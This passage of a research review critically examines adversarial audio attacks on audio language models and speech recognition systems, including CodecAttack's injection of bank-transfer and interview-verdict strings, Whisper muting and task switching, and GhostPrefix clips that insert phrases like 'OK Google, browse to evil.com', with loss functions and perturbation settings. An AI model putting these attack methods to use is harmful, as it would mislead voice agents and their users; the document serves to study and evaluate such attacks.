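| Scenario | Carriers | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank agent | 50 speech | 88 / 2 | 82 / 66 | 48 / 0 |
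| Interview, English | 25 speech | 88 / 8 | 84 / 76 | 36 / 0 |
| Interview, Mandarin | 24 speech | 29.2 / 20.8 | 20.8 / 20.8 | 25 / 8.3 |
| AI-music screening | 40 music | 100 / 85 | 92.5 / 65 | 97.5 / 65 |
| Copyright check | 45 music | 100 / 88.9 | 100 / 84.4 | 100 / 77.8 |

MP3, another codec not used in training the attack, made little difference at ordinary bitrates. For Qwen2-Audio in the bank scenario, the success rate was 74% at 64 kbps and 90% at 192 kbps. At 32 kbps it was 8%, compared with 50% for Opus.

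AAC-LC had a much larger effect on speech than on music. Roh and colleagues suggest that music has enough bass to mask the perturbation at low frequencies, so the codec preserves it. To explain why the attack still worked on Qwen2.5-Omni with speech, they measured how far AAC-LC shifts the output of a model's audio encoder, as a fraction of the shift the attack had produced. They say the attack works when this ratio is at most 0.09. The ratio may well be relevant, but there is little evidence for that threshold. Qwen2.5-Omni's ratio at 64 kbps is 0.093, yet the attack succeeded there 54% of the time. They also place Audio Flamingo 3 above the threshold, although they couldn't measure its ratio because of a software incompatibility.

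Audio Flamingo 3 was the hardest model to attack in the bank scenario but as easy as the others on music. Roh and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the target, rather than the model's architecture, accounts for the gap. That doesn't follow, since the same complex targets succeeded 88% of the time on Qwen2-Audio. Audio Flamingo 3 also produced the interview verdict, which is a short target, in only 36% of attempts. In both English scenarios where attacks on it did poorly, the carriers are speech. Testing the same target on speech and on music would help separate the effect of the carrier from that of the target's complexity.

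The drop with Mandarin carriers also has more than one possible cause. The system prompt was always in English, and Roh and colleagues suggest that the attack works better when the carrier and the prompt share a language. They didn't test the Mandarin recordings with a Mandarin prompt, so something else about those 24 recordings, such as their length or sound quality, could be responsible.

### The comparison with a waveform attack

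The most quoted comparison is between CodecAttack and a waveform attack with the same codec training, the same number of steps and roughly the same signal-to-noise ratio. On Qwen2-Audio in the bank scenario, with Opus at 128 kbps, CodecAttack succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts (88%) and the waveform attack in 13 of 50 (26%). Roh and colleagues attribute the gap to how the codec treats the two perturbations.

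Their figures make that doubtful at higher bitrates. The waveform attack's success rate was 24% at 64 kbps, 22% at 96 kbps, and 26% at both 128 and 192 kbps. If Opus were destroying the perturbation, gentler compression should have helped more than that. The waveform attack may instead have mostly failed before any compression. Its success rate on uncompressed audio would settle the matter, but they don't report one. The comparison does show that working in EnCodec's code was far more effective under this training recipe, but not how much of the 62-point gap is due to compression.

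Roh and colleagues also tried the attack with two other neural codecs, Mimi and DAC, in place of EnCodec. On 19 of the copyright clips, both versions succeeded 36.8% of the time without compression and kept that rate at 128 kbps, while EnCodec reached 100% on the same clips. So the perturbations survived compression, but most of the attacks had failed even without it. The perturbation limits may not be comparable either. Roh and colleagues say they scaled the limits to each code's typical spread, but by their figures, the limit is 2% of the spread for EnCodec and four times the spread for Mimi.

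### Which results make up 85.5%

The abstract gives 85.5% as an average "across three realistic Audio LLM deployment scenarios and three target models" but doesn't list the results that were averaged. In the waveform comparison, the four CodecAttack results on Opus are 80%, 86%, 88% and 88%, which also average exactly 85.5%, but all four come from Qwen2-Audio in the bank scenario.

The most natural alternative selection doesn't give the same number, though another could. At the same perturbation limit, the results for all three models at 64, 128 and 192 kbps average 82.6% without the Mandarin interviews and 70.6% with them. These averages weight each combination of model, scenario and bitrate equally. Weighting each attempt equally instead gives 83.6% and 75.7%.

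The difference between 85.5% and 82.6% is small, but both figures combine results that vary widely. Without Mandarin, the averages by model are 92% for Qwen2-Audio, 88% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 67% for Audio Flamingo 3. For one model in one scenario, the result for that combination is more informative than either overall figure.

### How precise the rates are

With 50 attempts, chance alone can move a success rate by several points. The Wilson interval is a standard way of expressing this. For an observed rate $\hat p$ over $n$ attempts, its limits are

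$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Unlike the simpler "plus or minus" formula, it gives sensible limits when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. For 45 successes out of 45, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's runs from 92% to 100%.

| Result at Opus 128 kbps | Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
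|---|---|---|---|
| CodecAttack, Qwen2-Audio, bank | 44 of 50 | 88% | 76–94% |
| Waveform attack, Qwen2-Audio, bank | 13 of 50 | 26% | 16–40% |
| CodecAttack, Audio Flamingo 3, bank | 24 of 50 | 48% | 35–61% |
| CodecAttack, Qwen2.5-Omni, English interview | 21 of 25 | 84% | 65–94% |
| CodecAttack, Qwen2.5-Omni, Mandarin interview | 5 of 24 | 20.8% | 9–40% |

The gap between CodecAttack and the waveform attack is too large to be due to chance. If both attacks used the same 50 recordings, CodecAttack must have succeeded on at least 31 where the waveform attack failed. The drop with Mandarin carriers, whatever its cause, is also too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences, such as 88% and 82% for the two Qwen models in the bank scenario, don't show that one model is more vulnerable than the other.

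The intervals assume that the attempts are independent, which is uncertain in the bank scenario. The main text describes 50 speech carriers, while the appendix describes 25 clips. The appendix also lists five categories of target with five phrasings each, which would make 25 targets, but gives the total as 50. If each clip was used twice, the two attempts would probably tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the effective sample size is 25, and the interval around 88% widens to 70–96%.

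The test of target length is far less precise. Roh and colleagues varied the target from 2 to 32 words on Qwen2-Audio, with three music clips for each length. For targets of up to 8 words, all three attacks succeeded at 24 kbps and above. Success declined at 15 to 20 words and collapsed at 32. Three successes out of three give an interval of 44% to 100%, so the test supports a general decline with length but no particular cut-off. They acknowledge that the sample is small, but elsewhere they say that the attack "reliably injects targets up to 20 words", which three clips per length can't establish.

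A longer target has more tokens to get right, and the loss also rose, from 0.011 to 0.052 for the longest targets. If the loss is an average per token and a 32-word target has about 40 tokens, the probability of the whole string is $e^{-0.052\times 40}$, or about 12%. With a loss of 0.011, it would have been about 64%.

A narrow interval also doesn't show that the rate measures the right thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish sampling error from validity, which is whether a measurement reflects what it is supposed to. They show that many comparisons of attack success rates lack validity, and that more attempts wouldn't fix this. A target-substring rate is direct evidence only that altered recordings led to outputs containing the string, for one model, one set of prompts and recordings, and one compression setting.

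### Did the attack cause the string?

An output can contain the target string for reasons unrelated to the attack. A tester can measure how often this happens by running the same carriers through the same model, prompt and codec without the perturbation. If a share $R$ of the altered recordings and a share $B$ of the unaltered ones produce the string, the attack caused the string to appear for at least $R-B$ of the recordings. When $R$ is 88%, the attack caused all of the successes if $B$ is zero, but it may have caused success for as few as 28% of the recordings if $B$ is 60%.

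Roh and colleagues don't report a success rate for unaltered carriers. The "Clean" column in their tables is for altered recordings that haven't been compressed, so it isn't a control.

Unmodified inputs can have high success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a jailbreak study in which 160 supposedly harmful requests counted as successes 31% to 52% of the time without a jailbreak, depending on the model. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

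They also found that sending each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that makes the output very random, produced at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, though with a different judge. A control should therefore get as many tries as the attack.

A second control replaces the perturbation with random noise of the same size to test whether any disturbance would have succeeded. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) ran this control for a universal perturbation on Qwen2-Audio in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*. They added each of five random noise signals to 1,000 recordings from each of three datasets. None of the outputs matched a target, whereas their optimised perturbations succeeded between 72.8% and 92.6% of the time on average, depending on the target.

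Ziv and colleagues add their perturbation to the waveform, not to the model's internal vectors as Roh and colleagues describe. The attack uses the model's encoder only to compute gradients, so the attacker needs no more control over the deployed system than in CodecAttack.

The zero for random noise is convincing but not surprising. The whole output, after normalising, had to match the target, which was "Hey Qwen", "Unlock the door" or "I will delete your data", and ordinary speech with some noise added would almost never produce such a match. A random-noise control is more informative when the outcome is common. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case, an untargeted attack on the same model. An attack counted as a success when the model was more uncertain about its output than for 99% of unaltered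 recordings. At the smaller of two noise levels, optimised noise succeeded 15.45% of the time and random noise 5.65%, so more than a third of the apparent success would have occurred without optimisation.

For attacks that depend on a trigger, the matching control is the success rate without the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors that an attacker plants in a model during training to suppress the transcript when a particular person speaks. On the largest Whisper model tested, the backdoor worked on 86.8% of the target speakers' recordings on average and misfired on 0.9% of other people's, which shows that the target speaker's voice triggered it.

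CodecAttack lacks such controls, and its base rate probably depends on the scenario. A bank agent asked about a balance would hardly ever reply with one particular sentence confirming a transfer. In the interview scenario, Roh and colleagues chose recordings of underqualified candidates so that a favourable verdict would be due to the perturbation. This is a sensible precaution, but it assumes that the model can recognise a weak candidate and will rate one poorly. Language models often give generous ratings, and "Strongly Recommend Advancing" is presumably one of a few verdicts that the system prompt allows.

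Some of the failed attacks can stand in for the missing control. In the music-screening task, the attack without codec training never produced the target on Qwen2-Audio in 40 attempts at each of three low bitrates. At the smallest perturbation limit and 16 kbps, the full attack also scored zero on all three models. Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni never gave the favourable verdict for any Mandarin interview at that limit, with any codec. So the models don't seem to produce these exact strings readily, and the attack probably caused most of the successes. These failures don't fully replace the control, because heavily compressed audio with the remains of a perturbation differs from the original recording.

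One of the interview results may reflect the base rate. At the smallest limit, Qwen2-Audio's success rate on English interviews was 4%, or one recording out of 25, for Opus at 16, 24 and 32 kbps and for AAC-LC at all four bitrates. Perhaps the attack survived all seven compression settings on one recording and failed on the other 24, or perhaps the model would have recommended one candidate anyway. Running the model on the 25 unaltered recordings would show which explanation is right.

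For the music tasks, a low base rate for the target string isn't enough to show that the attack changed the system's decision. A copyright checker might output "I found no copyrighted material" for an unaltered track and "no copyright match" for the altered one. Only the second contains the target string, but the decision is the same. Roh and colleagues give the genres of their clips (jazz, classical, calm and Christmas jazz) without saying whether any were AI-generated or under copyright. If none were, the target verdict would be correct, and a 100% success rate on the copyright task would show that the attack controlled the wording without changing the outcome. A tester should use tracks that the system flags when unaltered, and report both how often the string appeared and how many verdicts the attack reversed.

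### Did an action follow?

Roh and colleagues describe their targets as harmful actions, and one of the five categories in the bank scenario is tool-call injection. However, they measured only text and report no tool call, transfer or change to an account.

Whether the target string leads to an action depends on how the agent is built. If software scans the model's output for commands, the right string may be enough to trigger one. If the agent uses a separate, structured channel for tool calls, a sentence saying that a transfer has gone through can only mislead whoever reads it. A tool call also usually has to follow an exact format with quotation marks, colons and brackets, but the scoring rule's normalisation deletes punctuation before comparing. A call that no program could parse because its punctuation is wrong would therefore still count as a success.

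There is also no breakdown by category. If the 50 bank targets were divided evenly, ten were tool calls. The overall success rate of 88% on Qwen2-Audio means that six targets failed, and all six could have been among those ten. The success rate for tool calls could then be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

A target-substring success rate is even weaker evidence that a model would disclose secrets. One of the categories covers PINs, but the attacker chooses the target string in advance, so learns nothing when the model outputs it. The test therefore can't show a leak. To show one, a tester would have to place a secret the attacker doesn't know in the agent's context and check whether the model outputs it.

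Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an absurd criterion, that a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". This rule is precise but has nothing to do with safety. A bank's confirmation sentence is much more relevant, but the tester still has to show what it leads to.

Other researchers have measured more of the steps between a model's words and its actions. Chen and colleagues test tool misuse with targets written as structured tool calls, which they keep separate from targets that are ordinary replies. The scoring instructions in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which deals with text agents, count a tool call as correct only if the function name and the exact arguments match. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), which deals with audio agents, compares the execution outcomes of the user's instructions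 with those of the injected ones.

*Not an A11y* (2026), which studies agents that operate Android phones, usefully labels whether an agent adopts the injected instruction in its reasoning or plan, takes at least one unauthorised step towards the attacker's goal, or completes the attack. Quoting or summarising the malicious text doesn't count as adopting it, whereas a quotation containing the target counts as a success under a target-substring rule.

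Even a real tool call may not result in a transfer, since a bank would normally have further checks. Sadasivan and colleagues made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen, send money to X" in all ten runs at every setting they tried, but they describe this as a basic test that leaves out safeguards such as password checks for sending money. Roh and colleagues don't test such checks either, so their success rate is best read as the probability of passing one stage, with later stages still to be measured.

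### Would a listener notice?

Roh and colleagues report separate measures of audio quality, which the success rate does not capture. In the comparison with the waveform attack, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 5.8 dB. For the copyright clips, the ratio at the same limit varied widely but averaged 0 dB, the level at which the perturbation is as strong as the music.

Nearly all of this difference came from the perturbation rather than from EnCodec, at least for music. On the 19 clips with both measurements, the ratio was −1.6 dB relative to the original recording and −1.1 dB relative to the same recording passed through EnCodec without an attack.

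The next table compares speech quality with success rates in the bank scenario. PESQ estimates how good speech sounds, on a scale from about 1 to 4.6, and STOI estimates how intelligible it is, from 0 to 1. The success rates are for Opus at 128 kbps.

| Perturbation limit | Signal-to-noise ratio | PESQ | STOI | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 dB | 2.63 | 0.96 | 60% | 28% | 6% |
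| 1.0 | 6.1 dB | 1.69 | 0.90 | 88% | 82% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 3.7 dB | 1.33 | 0.85 | 92% | 90% | 68% |

At the middle limit, a listener could still understand the caller but would hear a badly degraded recording. Roh and colleagues accept this, writing that an attack needs energy in the bands a codec preserves to survive compression, and that this energy is audible. At the lowest limit the speech sounds better, but success on Qwen2.5-Omni falls from 82% to 28%. Each success rate therefore applies only to the audio quality in the same row.

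For music, they say that the altered tracks keep their genre character and wouldn't seem obviously corrupted to a casual listener. They report no listening test, and the claim seems doubtful for many clips because the perturbation is as loud as the music. But the signal-to-noise ratio is a weak guide to perception, as Ziv and colleagues point out. Settling the question requires asking listeners, as the researchers did in *Piggybacking on Perception*. Other attacks use a much quieter perturbation. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 dB in every run, but success there means added transcription errors, so its success rates can't be compared with CodecAttack's.

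How much audibility matters depends on who is listening. When a bank's voice agent handles an entire call, no one may be listening, and noise on the line is common. A recruiter might play back an interview. A musician who uploads a track wants people to enjoy it, so audible damage would defeat the purpose. The music clips also have the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

### Would another model be affected?

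Roh and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of the three models, with white-box access each time, and they state that perturbations made for one model don't transfer to the other two. Their results show that the method works on three open models, but are no evidence that a recording prepared on one of them would work on a closed commercial system. The researchers suggest optimising against several models at once but leave that to future work.

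The rates are also an uncertain basis for ranking the models. A low rate on Audio Flamingo 3 could mean that the model resists the attack or that the search needed more steps or a larger perturbation. Its success rate in the bank scenario rose from 48% to 68% at the highest limit, so at least part of its apparent resistance depends on the attack settings.

The scoring rule can favour one model over another as well. If a rule correctly detects a share $t$ of the true successes and wrongly accepts a share $u$ of the failures, and the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

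$$t\alpha+u(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge scores each with 80% accuracy. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the two systems.

A substring rule can go wrong in the same way if the tester wants to know whether the model complied, since some models may quote the target while refusing, or comply but paraphrase it, more often than others. The tester could estimate $t$ and $u$ by reading a sample of each model's outputs, including both successes and failures. Roh and colleagues don't report doing this, so the gap between Audio Flamingo 3 and the Qwen models may partly reflect how each one phrases its answers.

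## Results on transcription models

Researchers have reported success rates close to 100% on transcription models since 2018. Most early attacks needed the recording in advance, while later ones use a single clip that works when placed before any speech. The later attacks are harder to build, and their success depends more on the target and on how the model produces text.

### One perturbation for one recording

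On DeepSpeech, the probability of a phrase is the sum over every frame-by-frame spelling that reduces to it. With three frames, for example, "no" can come from "nno", "noo", "n-o", "-no" or "no-", where the hyphen stands for the blank symbol. Carlini and Wagner write the sum as

$$\Pr(y^*\mid x)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(y^*)}\ \prod_{i} p_i(\pi_i)$$

Here $\Pi(y^*)$ is the set of spellings that fill the available frames and reduce to the target, and $p_i(\pi_i)$ is the probability of symbol $\pi_i$ in frame $i$. The negative logarithm of this sum is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which developers also use to train these models. With this loss, the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance which frame should produce which letter. The library sentence has 26 characters plus a blank between the two o's of "noon", so it needs at least 27 of the ferry recording's 500 frames.

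Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from the Common Voice collection and chose ten incorrect target phrases for each, leaving out any that were too long for the recording. They had white-box access and fed the audio directly to the model, and every attack made it output the exact target phrase.

The loudness of the perturbation is a better measure of the attacks' difficulty than the 100% success rate, because the search had no fixed limit on loudness. It began with a generous limit and lowered it until no solution remained. The perturbation's peak averaged −31 dB relative to the carrier's, or about 3% of the carrier's peak amplitude. Each extra character in the target added roughly 0.1 dB, while longer carriers made the attack easier. At the maximum of 50 characters a second, the average rose to −18 dB, or about 13% of the carrier's peak. With classical music as the carrier, it was −20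 dB.

A second loss function brought the average down to −38 dB. The CTC loss keeps rewarding changes that make an already correct letter more certain, while the second loss stops once each letter is the most probable one in its frame. The recordings made with the second loss were only guaranteed to work with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable symbol in every frame. With beam search, which compares many candidate spellings, the transcript was often close to the target but not identical. A success rate on a transcription model therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the model.

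### Hiding the perturbation from listeners

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were quiet but often audible. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made use of masking, the effect by which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. They computed a masking threshold for each moment of the carrier and added a penalty to the loss:

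$$L=L_{\text{net}}+\alpha L_{\theta}$$

$L_{\text{net}}$ measures how improbable the target is, and $L_{\theta}$ grows when the perturbation rises above the threshold. The search first finds a small perturbation that works, then reshapes it to fit under the threshold. The weight $\alpha$ increases while the model still outputs the target and decreases when it doesn't. The second stage has no separate limit on loudness, so the perturbation can be fairly strong wherever the carrier hides it.

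Qin and colleagues had white-box access to Lingvo, an older model that, like Whisper, has an encoder and a decoder. They altered 1,000 audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, each with a different full sentence as its target, and every transcript matched its target exactly. The same model transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without an error. The targets were fairly favourable to the attack because they were about as long as the original sentences. Qin and colleagues considered much longer ones unrealistic and too difficult.

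They also ran a listening test with 80 people and excluded three who failed check questions. Listeners who heard one recording at a time reported noise in 23% of the altered recordings and 19% of the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. They reported noise in 66% of the recordings altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack. When listeners heard the original and the altered version together, they picked the original as the more natural one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The changes can thus fairly be called "imperceptible" to someone who hears only the altered recording, as a victim normally would.

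None of these recordings worked after simulated playback in a room. Qin and colleagues raised the success rate to about 50% by training for room echoes and masking together, but listeners then heard noise in 83% of the recordings. Only 81% of the echo-resistant recordings got through the masking stage, and it is unclear whether Qin and colleagues counted the other 19% as failures. If the 50% excludes them, the success rate over all the recordings would be about 40%.

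### English and German

Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, ran the Carlini and Wagner attack and the masking attack, with white-box access, on English and German versions of DeepSpeech. Each of the four main experiments had 40 cases per language. Both attacks succeeded in every case when the target was about as long as the original sentence, half as long, or the same except for one added negating word. When the target was 50% longer than the original, the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded in 39 of 40 cases in each language, and the masking attack succeeded in 38 in English and 39 in German.

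Success rates this high don't show which language is easier to attack, so Markert and colleagues compared the effort required. The plain attack first succeeded in fewer steps on the German model in all four experiments, and it succeeded with a significantly quieter perturbation in three. With masking, neither language was consistently easier to attack.

Markert and colleagues suggest that the closer match between spelling and sound in German might explain the difference. But the German model was also trained on less speech (162 hours, compared with 1,000 for the English one) and had a higher word error rate (15.1%, compared with 8.26%). They argue that accuracy alone can't explain why the German model was easier to fool but often harder to fool inaudibly. That is reasonable, but they tested only one model per language, and their significance tests cover variation between recordings, not between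 models. An English model trained on 162 hours of speech would be a useful comparison.

### One signal for many recordings

A per-recording attack can exploit features of its carrier, such as a syllable that already resembles part of the target, but a universal perturbation can't, and it must also suppress whatever words the speech contains. Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of perturbation in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*. They computed five per-recording perturbations that made a model output an empty transcript, then added them to other recordings. On average, these succeeded in only 0.7% and 2.7% of attempts on the two LibriSpeech test sets. A perturbation trained on the whole training set succeeded more than 99% of the time on the same model.

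Lu and colleagues also tried placing the signal in front of the speech. They had white-box access, used four-second clips and counted an attack as successful only if the whole transcript matched the target. They let the perturbation span the full range of 16-bit audio, which is effectively no limit, and they say that hiding the sound was not their aim.

The next table gives their success rates against LAS ("Listen, Attend and Spell") for clips placed before the speech. The LAS decoder selects which part of the audio to attend to for each token.

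| Target | Words | Success, easier test set | Success, harder test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty transcript | 0 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| "hello" | 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| "thank you" | 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| "carpe diem" | 2 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| "to be or not to be" | 6 | 66.9% | 71.8% |
| The same, with "that is the question" | 10 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| A sentence about Sisyphus | 26 | 0% | 0% |

Success falls steeply as targets get longer, and the "carpe diem" result suggests that rare words also make a target harder. But every clip was four seconds long, regardless of the target. Lu and colleagues noticed sounds resembling the target words in the clips, and a person needs roughly ten seconds to say 26 words, so the longest targets may have failed partly because the clip was too short. Using longer clips for longer targets would have tested this.

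The type of decoder mattered at least as much as the target. For "thank you", the success rate was 99.9% on LAS, 36–38% on RNN-T and at most 0.07% on a CTC model, although all three had the same kind of encoder. The LAS decoder attends only to the clip, produces the target and stops before it reaches the speech. A CTC model must output a symbol for every frame, and a clip at the start has little influence on later frames. RNN-T also works through the frames in order, but each output depends on the text so far, so early errors can affect the rest of the transcript.

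DeepSpeech is also a CTC model, and Carlini and Wagner's attack on it had no failures. Their perturbation covered the whole recording, and they knew every word in it. A claim that CTC models are robust therefore has to specify the attack. It also has to specify the amplitude limit, because attacks on RNN-T with an empty transcript as the target succeeded 41–47% of the time with effectively no limit, but 3–4% of the time when no sample of the clip could exceed about 6% of full scale.

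### Silencing Whisper and switching its task

Whisper's starting tokens set the language and the task, which is either "transcribe" or "translate". They are special tokens, meaning they don't correspond to any sound. Another special token, end-of-text, makes the decoder stop. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) searched for a clip that makes end-of-text the most probable first token whatever speech follows, which leaves the transcript empty.

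Raina and colleagues had white-box access to eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and computed a separate clip for each. Each clip lasts 0.64 seconds, and its amplitude stays within 2% of the maximum. On 2,939 LibriSpeech recordings that they hadn't used to compute the clips, between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts were empty. No transcripts were empty without a clip or with a random one, so the optimised signal caused the effect. For two of the models, they needed two or three random starts to find a strong enough clip, so a single search would not always have been enough.

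The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the tiny model, the recordings where it failed had transcripts averaging 75 words before the attack, compared with 18 words for those where it succeeded. The attack still cut the longer transcripts to an average of 11 words, mostly by deleting text. The empty-transcript rule counts these cases as complete failures, so it understates how much speech the attack hid.

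The clips worked less well when Whisper had a different task. On French speech with the task token set to "translate", the clip for the tiny model still succeeded 99.9% of the time, but the one for the medium model succeeded only 10.5% of the time. The language and recordings also changed, so the task token may not fully explain the drop. Clips made for one size of Whisper model failed completely on other sizes.

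Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used a similar clip to make Whisper medium translate speech into English while its task token was still set to "transcribe". This attack has no fixed target string because the correct translation depends on the recording. They trained the clip, again with white-box access, to make the model's own translations likely, then used a language detector to measure the probability that the output was English.

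For French speech, this probability averaged 42.9% with a 0.64-second clip whose amplitude was limited to 0.02, and 62.4% with a limit of 0.2. With a 5.12-second clip and a limit of 2.0, it was 98.2%. Audio samples for Whisper normally run from −1 to 1, so a limit of 2.0 is no real restriction, and this longer clip may have been very loud.

In this case, the average probability of 42.9% is roughly the share of recordings on which the attack worked, because the output for each recording was either almost entirely English or not English at all.

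English output is not necessarily a good translation, however. Raina and Gales also report BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. For French, the strong attack scored 17.5, about the same as Whisper's normal translation mode. For Russian, the attack produced English nearly as often as for French (95.4% of the time), but the translations were much worse. BLEU was 10.4, compared with 14.6 in translation mode, and the word error rate was 96.8%, compared with 61.6%.

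### GhostPrefix

The attacks on Whisper's special tokens can silence the model or change its task, but they don't insert words of the attacker's choice. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, do this with a clip played before live speech. With white-box access to 13 models, they computed one clip per model for each kind of attack and tested the clips on LibriSpeech recordings.

In the "prompted" attack, the transcript should start with the attacker's phrase and continue with what the user really said. The training target is the phrase $y_p$ followed by the model's normal transcript $f(x)$:

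$$\min_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,L\big(f(d\oplus x),\ y_p\,\|\,f(x)\big)$$

where $d\oplus x$ is the clip followed by the recording, $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training recordings, and $\|$ joins the two texts. The phrase was "Give me a wrong answer", and an attempt succeeded if the transcript began with it. In the "targeted" attack, the whole transcript had to be "OK Google, browse to evil.com", with nothing from the user. That requires the decoder to stop early, as in the muting attack.

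A post-prefix word error rate measures how much the prompted attack damages the rest of the transcript. It leaves out the inserted phrase and compares the remaining text with the model's normal transcript, so it doesn't count mistakes the model would have made anyway.

| Model | Prompted: success | Prompted: post-prefix word error rate | Targeted: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 99.7% | 0.16 | 95.3% |
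| Whisper base | 98.7% | 0.13 | 98.7% |
| Whisper small | 92.1% | 0.12 | 99.6% |
| Whisper medium | 97.1% | 0.10 | 98.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 92.6% | 0.19 | 83.9% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 98.0% | 0.21 | 96.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, three CTC models | 94.2–99.9% | 0.01–0.04 | not reported |
| OmniASR, two CTC models | 99.6–99.8% | 0.02–0.04 | not reported |
| OmniASR, two models with a language-model decoder | 99.9–100% | 0.02 | 91.5–91.8% |

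Liu and colleagues report an average post-prefix error rate of 0.082 and describe the rest of the transcript as largely undisturbed. That is true of the other models, but the Whisper models average 0.15, or nearly three wrong words in a typical 18-word recording. A separate experiment on clip length also seems to report how many transcripts had both the phrase and everything after it intact. For Whisper base this was 34.6%, although 98.7% of the transcripts began with the phrase. An attacker who wants the insertion to go unnoticed would care more about the lower figure.

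Lu and colleagues hardly ever succeeded in replacing the whole transcript of a CTC model. The prompted attack's results on CTC models do not contradict this, because that attack is meant to make the model transcribe the speech that follows the clip, which a CTC model does anyway. Liu and colleagues report no targeted results for CTC models, so their average of 93.4% for the targeted attack can cover at most eight of the 13 models. But the eight published rates average 94.4%.

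Another weakness of the prompted rule is that a person who said "Give me a wrong answer" just before the user spoke would also pass it. Liu and colleagues mention that, without further shaping, their clips can sound like distorted speech. The effect of clip length also suggests that the clips may work as speech. On Whisper base, the success rate was 98.7% with a one-second clip, 45.5% with half a second and 0.2% with a quarter of a second, which is far too short to say the phrase. A useful control would be an ordinary recording of the phrase at the same low volume, with listeners asked whether they could make out any words.

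Twenty people rated how natural some clips sounded, and the average was 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for real environmental sounds. But those clips were made to be played through a loudspeaker and modelled on a phone notification or a car horn. The clips used to measure the success rates in the table were not disguised in this way, and nobody rated them.

Clip lengths and perturbation limits also differ between models, which makes the effect of model size hard to judge. The prompted clips lasted 1 to 1.5 seconds with a limit of 0.02 or 0.03, and the targeted clips lasted 1.75 to 3 seconds with a limit of 0.05. Whisper large-v3 had the longest targeted clip but the lowest success rate, so it was probably the hardest to attack. Smaller differences, such as the five points between small and medium in the prompted attack, could come from computing only one clip per model.

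Liu and colleagues write that their two sentences are arbitrary and that any others would work. But they tested only one five-word sentence for each attack in this part of the study, and the three playback targets were even shorter. Success fell sharply with length on LAS, so the claim needs to be tested with longer targets.

### Older results on newer models

Some older findings hold on newer systems. Olivier and Raj showed that per-recording targeted attacks also work on Whisper. Ma and colleagues repeated the muting attack on Qwen2-Audio, where a 0.64-second clip never worked but a 3.2-second one almost always did. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong (2025) studied the muting attack on a single transcription model, aiming to partially suppress the transcript.

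Other findings still come only from older models. Markert and colleagues rebuilt the masking attack of Qin and colleagues for DeepSpeech, but none of the Whisper attacks above uses a masking threshold or varies the length of the target, as Lu and colleagues did. No one has repeated the comparison of English and German on a multilingual model such as Whisper, where both languages would at least share the same parameters.

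Work on newer models often doesn't measure whether an attack produced the transcript the attacker wanted. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* covers Whisper large, VibeVoice-ASR and Qwen3-ASR, but its transcription examples (2026) come with word error rates, which only show damage to the transcript. Old attack recordings can't replace new tests either. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, attacks built on CTC models raised Whisper small's word error rate by only about half a percentage point or less.

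In the table below, "known" means that the attacker has the recording when computing the perturbation. Limits without a unit are on the scale where 1 is the maximum.

| Study | Access | Target length | Perturbation limit | Scoring rule | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | White-box, recording known | Up to 50 characters a second | None fixed; −31 dB on average | Exact match | 100% |
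| Qin and colleagues | White-box, recording known | About the same as the original | Penalty above the masking threshold | Exact match | 100% |
| Markert and colleagues | White-box, recording known | From half to 1.5 times the original | As in the two attacks above | Model transcribes the target | 95–100% |
| Lu and colleagues, clip before speech, LAS | White-box, recording unknown | 0 to 26 words | 4 s, full 16-bit range | Whole transcript is the target | 0–100% |
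| Raina and colleagues | White-box, recording unknown | Empty | 0.64 s, 0.02 | Empty transcript | 97.8–99.7% |
| Raina and Gales, French | White-box, recording unknown | No fixed string | 0.64 s at 0.02 to 5.12 s at 2.0 | Average probability of English | 42.9–98.2% |
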